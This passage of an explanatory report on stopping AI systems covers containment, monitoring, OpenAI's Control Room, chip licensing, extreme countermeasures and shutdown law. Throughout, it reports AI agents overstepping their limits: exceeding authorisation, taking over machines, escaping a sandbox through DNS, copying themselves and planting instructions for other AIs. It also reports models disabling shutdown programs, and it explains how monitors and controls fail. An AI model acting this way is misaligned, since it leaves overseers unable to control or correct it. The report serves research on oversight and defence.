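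These tools might fall short for several reasons. An outside attacker has to break in, which gives the tools a chance to detect the intrusion, but the retailer's agent starts inside with a valid key. Its normal work of starting servers and installing software also looks much like an attack. Malware detection often looks for programs that resemble known malicious ones, but an agent can write a new script each time. A firewall blocks forbidden connections but may not check messages sent over permitted ones. When a repair closes one route, an agent can also look for another, as OpenAI's agents did after the package server was rebuilt.

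These tools worked fairly well in AISI's July incident. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, and CIR Magazine reports that AISI contained the incident within about an hour. A later check of 122 test runs found 19 cases of unauthorised action in 10 of them. Containing the agents did not necessarily undo what they had done. According to CyberScoop, one had planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to find and follow them. Such instructions can still cause harm after the agent that wrote them has stopped.

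### When the system has already gained resources

Somani and colleagues reasonably warn that containment may fail once a system has gained significant resources undetected, but it doesn't always fail. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents had administrator-level access, and the company still locked them out.

How hard it is to contain a system after it escapes depends on the kind of resource it has gained. OpenAI's agents had gained access to other people's computers, which the owners can usually revoke once they know about it. Money and accounts under false names last longer, because somebody has to find them first. The most serious gain is a computer that can run a copy of the model. As far as the published accounts of the breach show, OpenAI's agents never had one, so they still depended on OpenAI's chips. A self-contained copy of the kind Air and colleagues produced doesn't depend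 on its original operator for anything.

Once copies can make further copies, delay can greatly increase the number that must be stopped. In the experiment across three continents, each new copy took about 54 minutes. If every copy of the same model makes one attempt in that time, and a third of attempts succeed, as in the laboratory, the number of copies grows by a third every 54 minutes. Starting from one copy, there would be between five and six after five and a half hours, roughly the time OpenAI took to begin stopping its test runs on 19 July, and well over a thousand after a day.

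These figures assume an endless supply of badly defended servers with the right chips, which most servers lack, so they are not a forecast. But the calculation shows how much ordinary security on other people's machines could help. In the same experiments, a larger Qwen model succeeded in only 6% of its attempts at the third server in a chain. At that rate, a single copy would become four or five in a day, and responders would have a realistic chance of finding them all.

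## Shutting down a system its operator still controls

If every copy of a model runs on machines its operator controls, the operator can stop the model with a command and doesn't have to search for copies. Staff still have to decide how much to shut down. A broader shutdown is more likely to stop whatever is misbehaving, but it also cuts off more people who were using the system harmlessly.

### What "off" can mean

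The table lists the steps from smallest to largest. The retailer is the one from the previous section, whose agent manages its cloud servers.

| Step | What stops | Cost to people who depend on the system |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a session | One conversation or task | The user loses unfinished work |
| Stopping an agent | All of that agent's tasks | Staff take over. The retailer's engineers have to add servers by hand when traffic rises |
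| Revoking credentials | The agent's access to other systems | Any other program that uses the same key fails too |
| Slowing or disabling a capability | One ability, such as browsing the web or answering questions about hacking | Legitimate users lose it as well, including people testing their own security |
| Returning to an older model | The newest version | Users lose its improvements, and software they adjusted to it may work badly |
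| Withdrawing the model | Every copy the developer runs | Every business that built on the model has to switch to another or stop |
| Halting training | Work on future models | Users lose nothing at first, but improvements arrive later |

Responders usually combine several shutdown methods. Early on 20 July, OpenAI shut down six computing environments that its agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. Later that day it blocked the ExploitGym test from running anywhere in the company. It then moved the research model's weights into restricted storage and deleted the copies researchers had been using. Without that last step, anyone with access to the weights could have restarted the model.

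How much other work a shutdown step disrupts depends on how the operator has set up its systems. Many of OpenAI's research jobs shared one credential for the package server, so the company could not revoke the misbehaving agents' access without also cutting off other jobs. Separate credentials would have let it block only the agents.

Returning to an older model can take a while. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update that had made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the full reversal took about 24 hours because staff wanted to avoid causing new problems. That delay was acceptable for flattery, but it would be slow for stopping a model that was breaking into other companies' systems.

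An accidental outage gives a rough idea of what users lose when a developer withdraws a model. On 10 June 2025 a routine software update disconnected some of OpenAI's servers from the network. At the worst point, about 35% of ChatGPT requests failed, and availability of the programming interface that businesses use fell to 75%. Full recovery took about 13 hours. A deliberate withdrawal would affect every request and might last much longer, though businesses could prepare by arranging access to a second developer's model.

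Even planned withdrawals cause trouble. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and planned to withdraw a related version from the programming interface three days later. By then 99.9% of usage had moved to a newer model, according to AI CERTs, a certification company, but the overlapping notices still confused developers, who would get no notice in an emergency.

A developer can withdraw a model from its own staff much more easily. IT Brief New Zealand describes an OpenAI model that tried to log in to other people's computing environments and issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. OpenAI halted internal access to the model and later restored it with tighter controls, which it deliberately kept strict at first and then relaxed.

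### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI's procedure since the Hugging Face breach has two half-hour stages. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitor in which small detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text. The detectors pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive AI investigators, which read the agent's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitor finding something concerning.

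For the most severe alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages safety, security and research staff at any hour. They have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they must pause the activity. Nearly an hour could therefore pass between the first sign and the pause, even if everyone follows the procedure.

That would still have been a large improvement over 19 July, when responders began stopping the test runs more than five and a half hours after the alert.

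The rule might not have stopped the test on 27 June, when on-call staff investigated an alert and let the test continue. They had confirmed that the alert was real, but the rule would have required a pause only if OpenAI had also classed it as severe. An agent scanning the internal network for open connections had set off the alert, and that might not have counted as severe. OpenAI is now defining severity and writing rules on who may stop a run and who must approve restarting it.

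OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it covers. It is compulsory for all trial-and-error training and testing that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers all use with tools.

OpenAI claims that this system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. According to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its researchers used what they had learned from the investigation to make their monitor better at finding the kinds of behaviour involved. If the deployed system includes those improvements, OpenAI has partly tested it on the case it was adjusted to fit, and it may do worse on an attack that looks different from the one in July.

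According to the same post, OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning but was not running them on the tests in which the attack began. Running them on those tests would probably have helped a great deal, whatever the exact timing.

The procedure also relies heavily on models' written reasoning, which can mislead. Pachocki said that OpenAI had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

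OpenAI is building software that would end a test if the staff it pages do not respond quickly, and its stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". False alarms would then stop work before anyone checked them. This is usually tolerable during training, because developers save their progress regularly and can restart from the last saved point. A false alarm that took down a service used by hospitals would be much harder to justify.

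### The automatic stop that failed

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model was answering a research question in a training sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should have followed but did not, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

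Detection worked well here, and the operator owned every machine involved. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, as the planned automatic stop suggests, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. OpenAI, quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, said the failure had led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". One danger of partial automation is that staff who expect a system to stop dangerous runs by itself may assume that a run still going is safe.

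OpenAI has since introduced a central stopping system called Control Room. Every research job must register with it and receive an identification number. The software that runs a model checks that a job is still authorised before producing any output for it. If a researcher or a monitor has withdrawn that authorisation, the software refuses the request. The job's own program may keep running, but it gets no further output from the model.

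This design does not depend on the job obeying an order to stop. It also fails safely, because according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, model output stops if Control Room itself breaks down. On 20 September, by contrast, a broken stopping mechanism left the run going. However, a fault in Control Room could interrupt every research job in the company.

Output ends within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. The delay exists because the software briefly stores each authorisation to avoid checking every request, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or monitor triggers the shutdown, so a faster switch would not have settled the confusion on 20 September about whether to use it.

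Control Room also cannot stop scripts that an agent has already started on other machines. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that OpenAI has published no independent test results, and no figures on how often it has used the system or how many false alerts have led to a stop.

### What companies stopped in 2026, and for how long

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work during the summer and autumn.

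| Company | What it stopped | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Leading models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | From just after the breach; OpenAI restarted jobs one by one, and many were still waiting on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Trial-and-error training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run of that kind | On hold until 28 August |
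| Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, announced on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training, testing and internal use with tools of its most capable models | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Open-ended |

Each company made these decisions itself. OpenAI gave the restart date of its largest run in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic reported its pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Beijing Business Today reported that Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) explains that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

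OpenAI ended its September training pause on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days, so it began on the day of the escape, five days before OpenAI announced it. (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September, which does not fit this timeline.) OpenAI resumed training only after barring internet access for the training of its leading models. It also decided not to resume the training run that had produced the escape, and to start a new one with more work on the model's behaviour. In July, by contrast, it had kept using a model that had already learned to get around the restrictions.

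Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet, and OpenAI then repaired the faults they had used. The company says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This leaves open whether a persistent agent could still reach the internet undetected.

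The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier that year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October. OpenAI therefore decided both when to stop training and when it was safe to resume, with little independent confirmation that it was safe.

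These pauses show that a leading developer can stop valuable work for safety reasons. OpenAI says the summer's security work caused "great cost and delays" to its research. But the September pause left ChatGPT and the public programming interface running, and GPT-6.1 Astra had never been released to the public when it was shelved. None of the pauses showed whether a company would withdraw a model that millions of people were using. That decision would be harder, since the company would lose revenue immediately and the shutdown would harm some customers. Whether a government could force a company to withdraw a model is a separate legal question.

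### The off-switch game

Control Room and similar systems work regardless of a model's goals, as long as the model cannot tamper with them. In July, OpenAI's agents took over several systems that were meant to restrict them, so it would help if models also had no reason to tamper.

A machine with a fixed goal usually has some incentive to avoid shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) examined what would change if the machine instead tried to do what a person valued, without being certain what that was.

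In their model the machine is considering an action whose value to the person is *U*. A positive *U* means the action would help, and a negative *U* means it would do harm. The machine can do one of three things:

- It can act without asking. The expected value is E[*U*], the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it or switches the machine off.

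Suppose the person knows *U* exactly. They will allow the action when *U* is positive and switch the machine off otherwise, so waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. Without the person, the best the machine can do is max(E[*U*], 0). Its gain from leaving the switch in human hands is therefore:

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

This gain can never be negative, because a well-informed person blocks the harmful cases and lets the good ones through, whereas the machine alone has to make one choice for all of them. The gain is zero if the machine can already determine with certainty whether *U* is positive or negative.

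Take an action with a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −20.

- Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0, so that is the machine's best choice alone.
- Waiting for the person is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The gain is 6. A machine that cared about the person's interests would want the off switch to work.

Real people make mistakes, which reduces the gain. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. The good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and contributes 6(1 − *e*). The bad action goes ahead with probability *e* and contributes −8*e*. Waiting is therefore worth 6 − 14*e*, which is better than switching off only if *e* is below 3/7, or about 43%.

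That seems like a generous limit, and in this example a worse judge does no great harm, because the machine would switch itself off. The result is more worrying when the machine assigns the good outcome a high probability, such as 90%. Acting without asking is then worth 9 − 2 = 7, while waiting is worth 9(1 − *e*) − 2*e*, or 9 − 11*e*. The machine should now bypass the person if they are wrong more than 2/11 of the time, about 18%. A person who is wrong 20% of the time is therefore a good enough judge in the first case but not in the second.

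### Objections to the game

The calculation relies on the machine's own probability estimates, which can be wrong. If the machine gives the good outcome a probability of 99%, it will bypass anyone who errs more than about 2% of the time, even if the true chance of harm is 40%. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) develops this objection and shows that mistakes in how designers set up such a machine can remove its incentive to accept shutdown. People most need the off switch when the machine has misunderstood them, but that misunderstanding may lead it to misjudge whether it needs their advice.

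Designers could respond by keeping the machine more uncertain, but it would then request approval more often, which makes careless approval more likely. In the original example, someone who approves everything lets through all the bad actions as well as the good ones, so waiting for that person's approval is worth 6 − 8 = −2, the same as acting without asking.

A machine's uncertainty about what people value also shrinks as it learns. Once it believes it has learned all it can from them, it has nothing to gain from letting them decide, even if its conclusions are wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

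The most basic objection is that nobody has shown that current AI agents make decisions this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a machine that puts the person's interests first and lacks only information about them. In July, some of OpenAI's agents noted that they were exceeding the user's authorisation but continued anyway, so a lack of information was not the problem. The game usefully describes what a designer should aim for and explains why certainty is dangerous, but it gives little reason to expect existing models to accept shutdown.

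### Do models resist being shut down?

In some tests, AI systems have interfered with their own shutdown. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list getting around shutdown mechanisms to finish a task among the behaviours that researchers have already observed. In one series of experiments, Palisade Research gave models simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models altered or disabled the shutdown program and kept working. In other tests, the blackmail and some of the self-copying also occurred after models learned that they were due to be shut down or replaced.

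Researchers disagree about why the models resisted shutdown. One explanation is self-preservation, which a model could learn from human writing or develop because staying on is useful for almost any goal. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed instead that Palisade's models might not have known which of two conflicting instructions mattered more, finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda told the models clearly that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared.

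Palisade ran further experiments with more models and clearer wording. Clear instructions often reduced the resistance, but some models still interfered with shutdown after being told explicitly not to. Ambiguous instructions therefore seem to explain part of the behaviour, but probably not all of it. A strong drive to finish the task, which training tends to reward, could explain much of the rest even if the models have no wish to survive.

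The cause makes little difference to an operator during an incident, since a disabled shutdown program is useless either way. It matters more for prevention. Better instructions should largely solve the problem if it comes from ambiguity, but if training has made models too persistent, developers need to change what they reward. OpenAI says it is now rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible.

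These experiments took place in artificial settings, often with a shutdown program that the model could easily edit. The real incidents of 2026 show less sign of resistance to shutdown. No published account of the July breach describes an agent resisting an attempt to stop it, and nothing in OpenAI's description of 20 September suggests that the model caused the automatic stop to fail. But both incidents are weak evidence about what a capable agent would do if it knew a shutdown was coming, because the models were trying to complete tasks and, as far as anyone has reported, had no such warning.

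## Stopping a system its operator no longer controls

Control Room works because every research job has to go through OpenAI's software to get output from a model. Anyone who has the weights and suitable chips can run the model without that software. A thief may have copied the weights, the developer may have published them, or an AI agent may have installed a copy on machines that nobody has identified. The developer can still shut down its own service, but that does not stop these copies.

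### Copies beyond the developer's reach

A stolen copy of a leading model is fairly hard to hide because it needs a lot of hardware. If the weights take up two terabytes and each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, the thief needs at least 25 chips just to load them. Investigators could start with data centres and cloud companies, but the search would still be hard, which is one reason to prevent the theft. Somani and colleagues recommend stronger security for weights and for the techniques used to train them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states should also know where advanced chips are.

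Open-weight models can be much smaller. The Qwen model that copied itself across three continents in Palisade's experiment has about 27 billion weights. Compressed to half a byte per weight, it takes up about 13.5 gigabytes and fits in the memory of a high-end gaming card. Many people may be running the same model for ordinary purposes, so finding a copy doesn't prove it is the dangerous one.

A copy's attacks may not reveal where it is running. Victims can trace an attack to an internet address, but that address may belong to a relay like the one OpenAI's agents set up on Hugging Face's platform in May.

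### A licence to run a chip

All of these copies need chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, has proposed using this dependence to control them. CNAS (2024) described an operating licence for data-centre AI chips, without which a chip would not run. Such a system could work as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own identity and a way to recognise the licensing authority's digital signature.
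2. The authority issues a signed licence that names the chip and has an expiry date.
3. The chip checks the signature, the name and the date before it starts work, and again at intervals.
4. If the licence has expired, the chip slows down or stops.

The authority can stop the chips by not renewing their licence. This doesn't require sending an order, so a rogue system can't keep the chips running by blocking incoming messages.

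With a 30-day licence, a chip could run for up to 30 days after the authority decided to stop it, and for about 15 days on average. A system that can copy itself within hours would have plenty of time to move elsewhere. Daily licences would shorten the delay, but a breakdown at the licensing authority could then stop hospitals' and banks' chips within a day.

A licence also identifies a chip but not what it is running. If responders know which data centre holds a rogue copy, the authority can let that site's licences expire. Otherwise, it could renew licences only for operators who had checked their machines and found nothing wrong. That would stop undiscovered copies, but it would also cut off every business whose operator couldn't finish checking in time. Some operators might miss a copy and still have their licences renewed.

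### Tampering, old chips and other countries

Versions of this technology already exist, but CNAS says they need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get around them, according to Axios. How much they need depends on the chip's owner. CNAS considers minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, which range roughly from owners with little reason to interfere to owners who openly attack the mechanism.

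Someone with physical access to a chip could try to replace its firmware (its built-in software), set back its clock or alter its circuits. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats protection against well-funded attackers, possibly including states, as an unsolved problem. A licence check in firmware would be the quickest to introduce, but an attacker might need to defeat it in only one place. Designers could instead build thousands of small security circuits into a chip, each able to block essential operations. These would be much harder to defeat but would require a new generation of chips.

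A rogue AI without human helpers couldn't open up a chip, so physical tampering is a bigger problem when weights are stolen, since the thief may be a government. Against an AI acting alone, the security of the firmware and the licensing authority's own computers matters more.

Chips already in use are another problem, because their owners might refuse a firmware update that added a licence. CNAS suggests using such updates to put an early form of the licence on exports already planned, especially to places where smuggling is likely. If the world's AI computing capacity doubled every year and every new chip needed a licence, unlicensed chips would provide half of the capacity after one year and an eighth after three. But as long as the old chips kept working, their number would not fall, and a rogue system might need only a few.

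Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to coordinate to include the mechanism in all such chips, as CNAS points out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* argues that licensing could make cooperation easier by giving each country more confidence that the others were complying. But the countries would first have to agree on who issues the licences. If every renewal needed the consent of all participating countries, any one of them could switch off everyone's chips, but if one country's consent were enough, any one of them could keep a rogue system running.

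In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, over concerns that its H20 chip might contain a backdoor. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'* quotes the company's security chief, David Reber, as writing that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". His objection has some force even against a publicly documented licence, which wouldn't be secret. Someone who stole the authority's signing key could license their own chips indefinitely, and an attacker could stop everyone else's chips by shutting the authority down.

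### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

As of early December 2026, governments and companies had made more progress on locating chips than on disabling them. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) sorts 20 hardware mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and notes that the engineering of those that policy proposals rely on remains largely unexamined.

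The main US bill is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China. Officials could verify a chip's location through inspections, company statements or a signal the chip sends when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Act would let officials find a diverted chip but not switch it off (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear*, 2026).

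Nvidia's own location software uses the time messages take to travel between a chip and the company's servers. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because ordinary network congestion could have delayed it. According to PC Gamer, the method probably can't do much better than identify the country.

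Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence monitoring software can't disable a chip or change how it behaves. Customers install it themselves, and smugglers could decline to use it, as Jacobs noted in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. Nvidia has since announced that it will require some specialist cloud providers outside the United States to run it. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

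The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the Act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. But Nvidia's recent expansion of Fleet Intelligence makes the industry's objection less convincing.

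On 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill, the last approval it needed from congressional leaders. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that this greatly increased the Act's chances of passing, but Congress had not yet passed the bill.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, quotes its text and objects that it allows "periodic" inspections. A smuggler who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the chips beforehand. The larger gap for responders to a rogue AI is that the clause Rehman quotes covers only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries,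 so it would not apply to chips that never left the United States.

A location check also doesn't show who is using a chip. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Those chips could pass a location check because they had never moved, and so could chips that a rogue AI agent rented under a false name.

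The Act's supporters deny that it would create a kill switch. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" one, but the clause it cites only limits what the Act may be "construed as requiring", which is weaker than a ban.

Foster originally wanted to go beyond tracking, telling Reuters in 2025 that his bill would also stop chips from starting up if they weren't properly licensed under export controls. He now plans to introduce a separate bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, with a check before the chip could connect. This is close to CNAS's idea, but a check made only at connection might not stop a chip already running.

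### Nuclear detonations in space

If a rogue AI had already spread worldwide, responders might consider far more destructive measures. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three that the United States could conceivably carry out alone and at short notice. He assumed the AI posed an imminent, catastrophic threat, and he left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre.

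The first option is to detonate nuclear warheads high above the Earth to destroy the electronics that the AI runs on. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that induces high voltages in wires and circuits. At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna and perhaps destroy a small component connected to it.

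A windowless building with metal siding would cut the strength of the electromagnetic pulse about tenfold, and large computing facilities may be better shielded than most buildings. Vermeer estimates that one detonation would produce more than 75% of peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land, about 15 million square kilometres, would take around 150 detonations. They would have to be spaced out in time so that the atmosphere could recover, and nobody knows how long that would take.

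The pulses could wreck power grids and communications that people would need to survive and to keep fighting the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulses may not be a viable option. Cutting power to the data centres would probably be better, if responders knew which ones to target.

### Shutting down the internet

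The aim of a global internet shutdown would be to stop the AI from copying itself further and coordinating its existing copies. The internet has few central points of failure, so Vermeer considers three ways of attacking it.

| Target | What the United States would have to do | How the AI might keep communicating |
|---|---|---|
| Routing, by which networks tell one another which addresses they can reach | Make nearly all the largest backbone companies, most of them probably foreign, withdraw their routes at once | Set up new routes through smaller or private networks |
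| DNS, the lookup system for website names | Take control of the 12 organisations that run the 13 root servers; nine have their headquarters in the United States | Use stored records or numerical addresses |
| Physical connections | Disconnect the 10 to 20 largest internet exchanges and important groups of undersea cables | Use private cables, satellites and connections within countries |

Vermeer thinks DNS might be the most feasible target, since the only three organisations that run its root servers from outside the United States are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, which are all friendly to it. But many computers keep their own copies of DNS records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. Losing DNS might also hurt the human responders more than the AI, because it exists mainly to let people use names, which they remember more easily than numbers.

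Disconnecting the largest exchanges and cables could disrupt most, but not all, internet traffic. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to counter a rogue AI. Even disconnecting the exchanges quickly would probably require rebuilding much of the internet's infrastructure beforehand, near-unanimous international agreement, and thousands of people at hundreds of sites.

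Any of these shutdowns could severely disrupt banking, public safety, industrial control systems and military operations. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove every copy, and organise that work without the internet.

### Sending AI against AI

Vermeer's third option is to release specialised AI tools against the rogue system. One kind, "digital vermin", would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. The other, a "hunter/killer" AI, would find copies of the rogue system and delete them.

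The main difficulty is keeping such a tool under control while making it strong enough to defeat the rogue AI. A tightly restricted hunter might lose to an unrestricted opponent, but one with more freedom could become a second rogue AI. Designers could build a kill switch into the digital vermin, but the rogue AI might find and use it. The hunter would have an important advantage in computing power, because its operators could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal what it used.

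These tools would probably do less damage to infrastructure than a nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown, though digital vermin would also take processing power from the computers' owners. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them "highly speculative".

He suggests that governments could combine the options by starting with AI tools, then shutting down the internet, and keeping the pulse as a last resort. The AI tools would come first because those that spread over the internet would have trouble reaching the rogue AI after a shutdown. He concludes that existing technical means are unlikely to be reliable or effective against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide.

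### Whether to prepare now

Critics can reasonably object that all of this is remote. OpenAI's agents did take over machines at Hugging Face in 2026, so it is too simple to say, as Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates has, that AI systems do not yet take over computers by themselves. But nobody has reported that the agents ran copies of their model there, and models have set up working copies of themselves on other people's servers only in experiments. Vermeer's scenario goes much further, assuming an AI that is deeply embedded in important systems and can survive without people to maintain its machines.

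The objection is a good reason not to build a nuclear plan around rogue AI today. It is a weaker argument against hardware controls, because they take a long time to introduce. If the Chip Security Act becomes law in December 2026 and the Commerce Department uses its full year, more than two and a half years will have passed since the bill was introduced. All that time would have gone into locating exported chips, which is easier than disabling them. A licensing system would also need secure designs, new chips and international agreement, and older chips would remain in use for years afterwards.

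Some preparation is useful even if the extreme scenario never happens. Governments could agree on emergency contacts with backbone companies and data centres, which would also help in a cyberattack. Vermeer argues that coordination before a crisis could allow quick local and national responses and reduce the need for drastic action by one country. Compulsory chip licences are harder to justify now, because they would give governments a powerful new means of control before engineers have shown that it is secure. Research into whether they can be made secure is worth starting early.

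### What remains possible for open-weight models

A developer has the most control over a model before publishing its weights. It can first offer the model through its own service, where it can monitor use and withdraw access, and publish the weights later if no serious problem appears. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't take them back.

If a published model turns out to be dangerous, websites can remove the file, which makes new copies harder to get but doesn't affect existing ones. Cloud companies can close accounts that are running a dangerous copy. They could also search their storage for the file's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents, but even a small change to the file produces a different fingerprint.

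Responders can download an open-weight model themselves, an advantage they may lack with a stolen model. They can test which weaknesses it exploits and warn the owners of vulnerable servers, making it harder for the model to spread. They can also learn how much memory and processing power it needs, which helps them decide which machines to search first.

Chip licences might eventually help stop open-weight models that need data-centre hardware. They wouldn't stop a model small enough to run on a gaming card unless governments extended licensing to consumer chips, which would affect far more people and be much harder to enforce. Until licensing is in place, responders would have to find each dangerous copy and get the machine's owner, an internet provider or the police to cut it off.

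## Legal power to order a shutdown

When a government wants a model stopped, the developer may be able to shut it down but decide not to, or may be unable to do so, at least without also cutting off millions of harmless users. Laws can address these problems separately. A shutdown power lets officials order a shutdown, while a shutdown duty requires developers to build and maintain a way of carrying it out.

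### Where these laws exist

The European Union has the clearest power. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the models behind services such as ChatGPT. Under Article 93 it can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

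This power is better suited to a dangerous product than to an emergency that unfolds in hours. The Commission may begin with a "structured dialogue" with the provider. Withdrawing a model from the European market also doesn't oblige the developer to stop running it elsewhere. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it might not apply to an unreleased model.

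The AI Act also requires that the people overseeing an AI system be able to halt it with a stop button or something similar, but only for systems in high-risk uses such as hiring or critical infrastructure. Lawmakers have postponed this requirement until December 2027 at the earliest.

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI let regulators suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. Like the EU's power, this one was designed mainly for use against companies that break the rules.

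The United States has no AI-specific federal law of either kind, but export controls have already led to a shutdown. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the restrictions applied only to foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. Export law would be an awkward basis for stopping a model that an American company runs only for its own American staff.

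In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down every copy they controlled of any model that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which California passed a year later, does not require a shutdown mechanism.

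States can also set conditions on the AI they buy. In September 2026 Oregon's governor ordered officials to develop safeguards for the state's AI purchases and to consider a kill switch for certain systems, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

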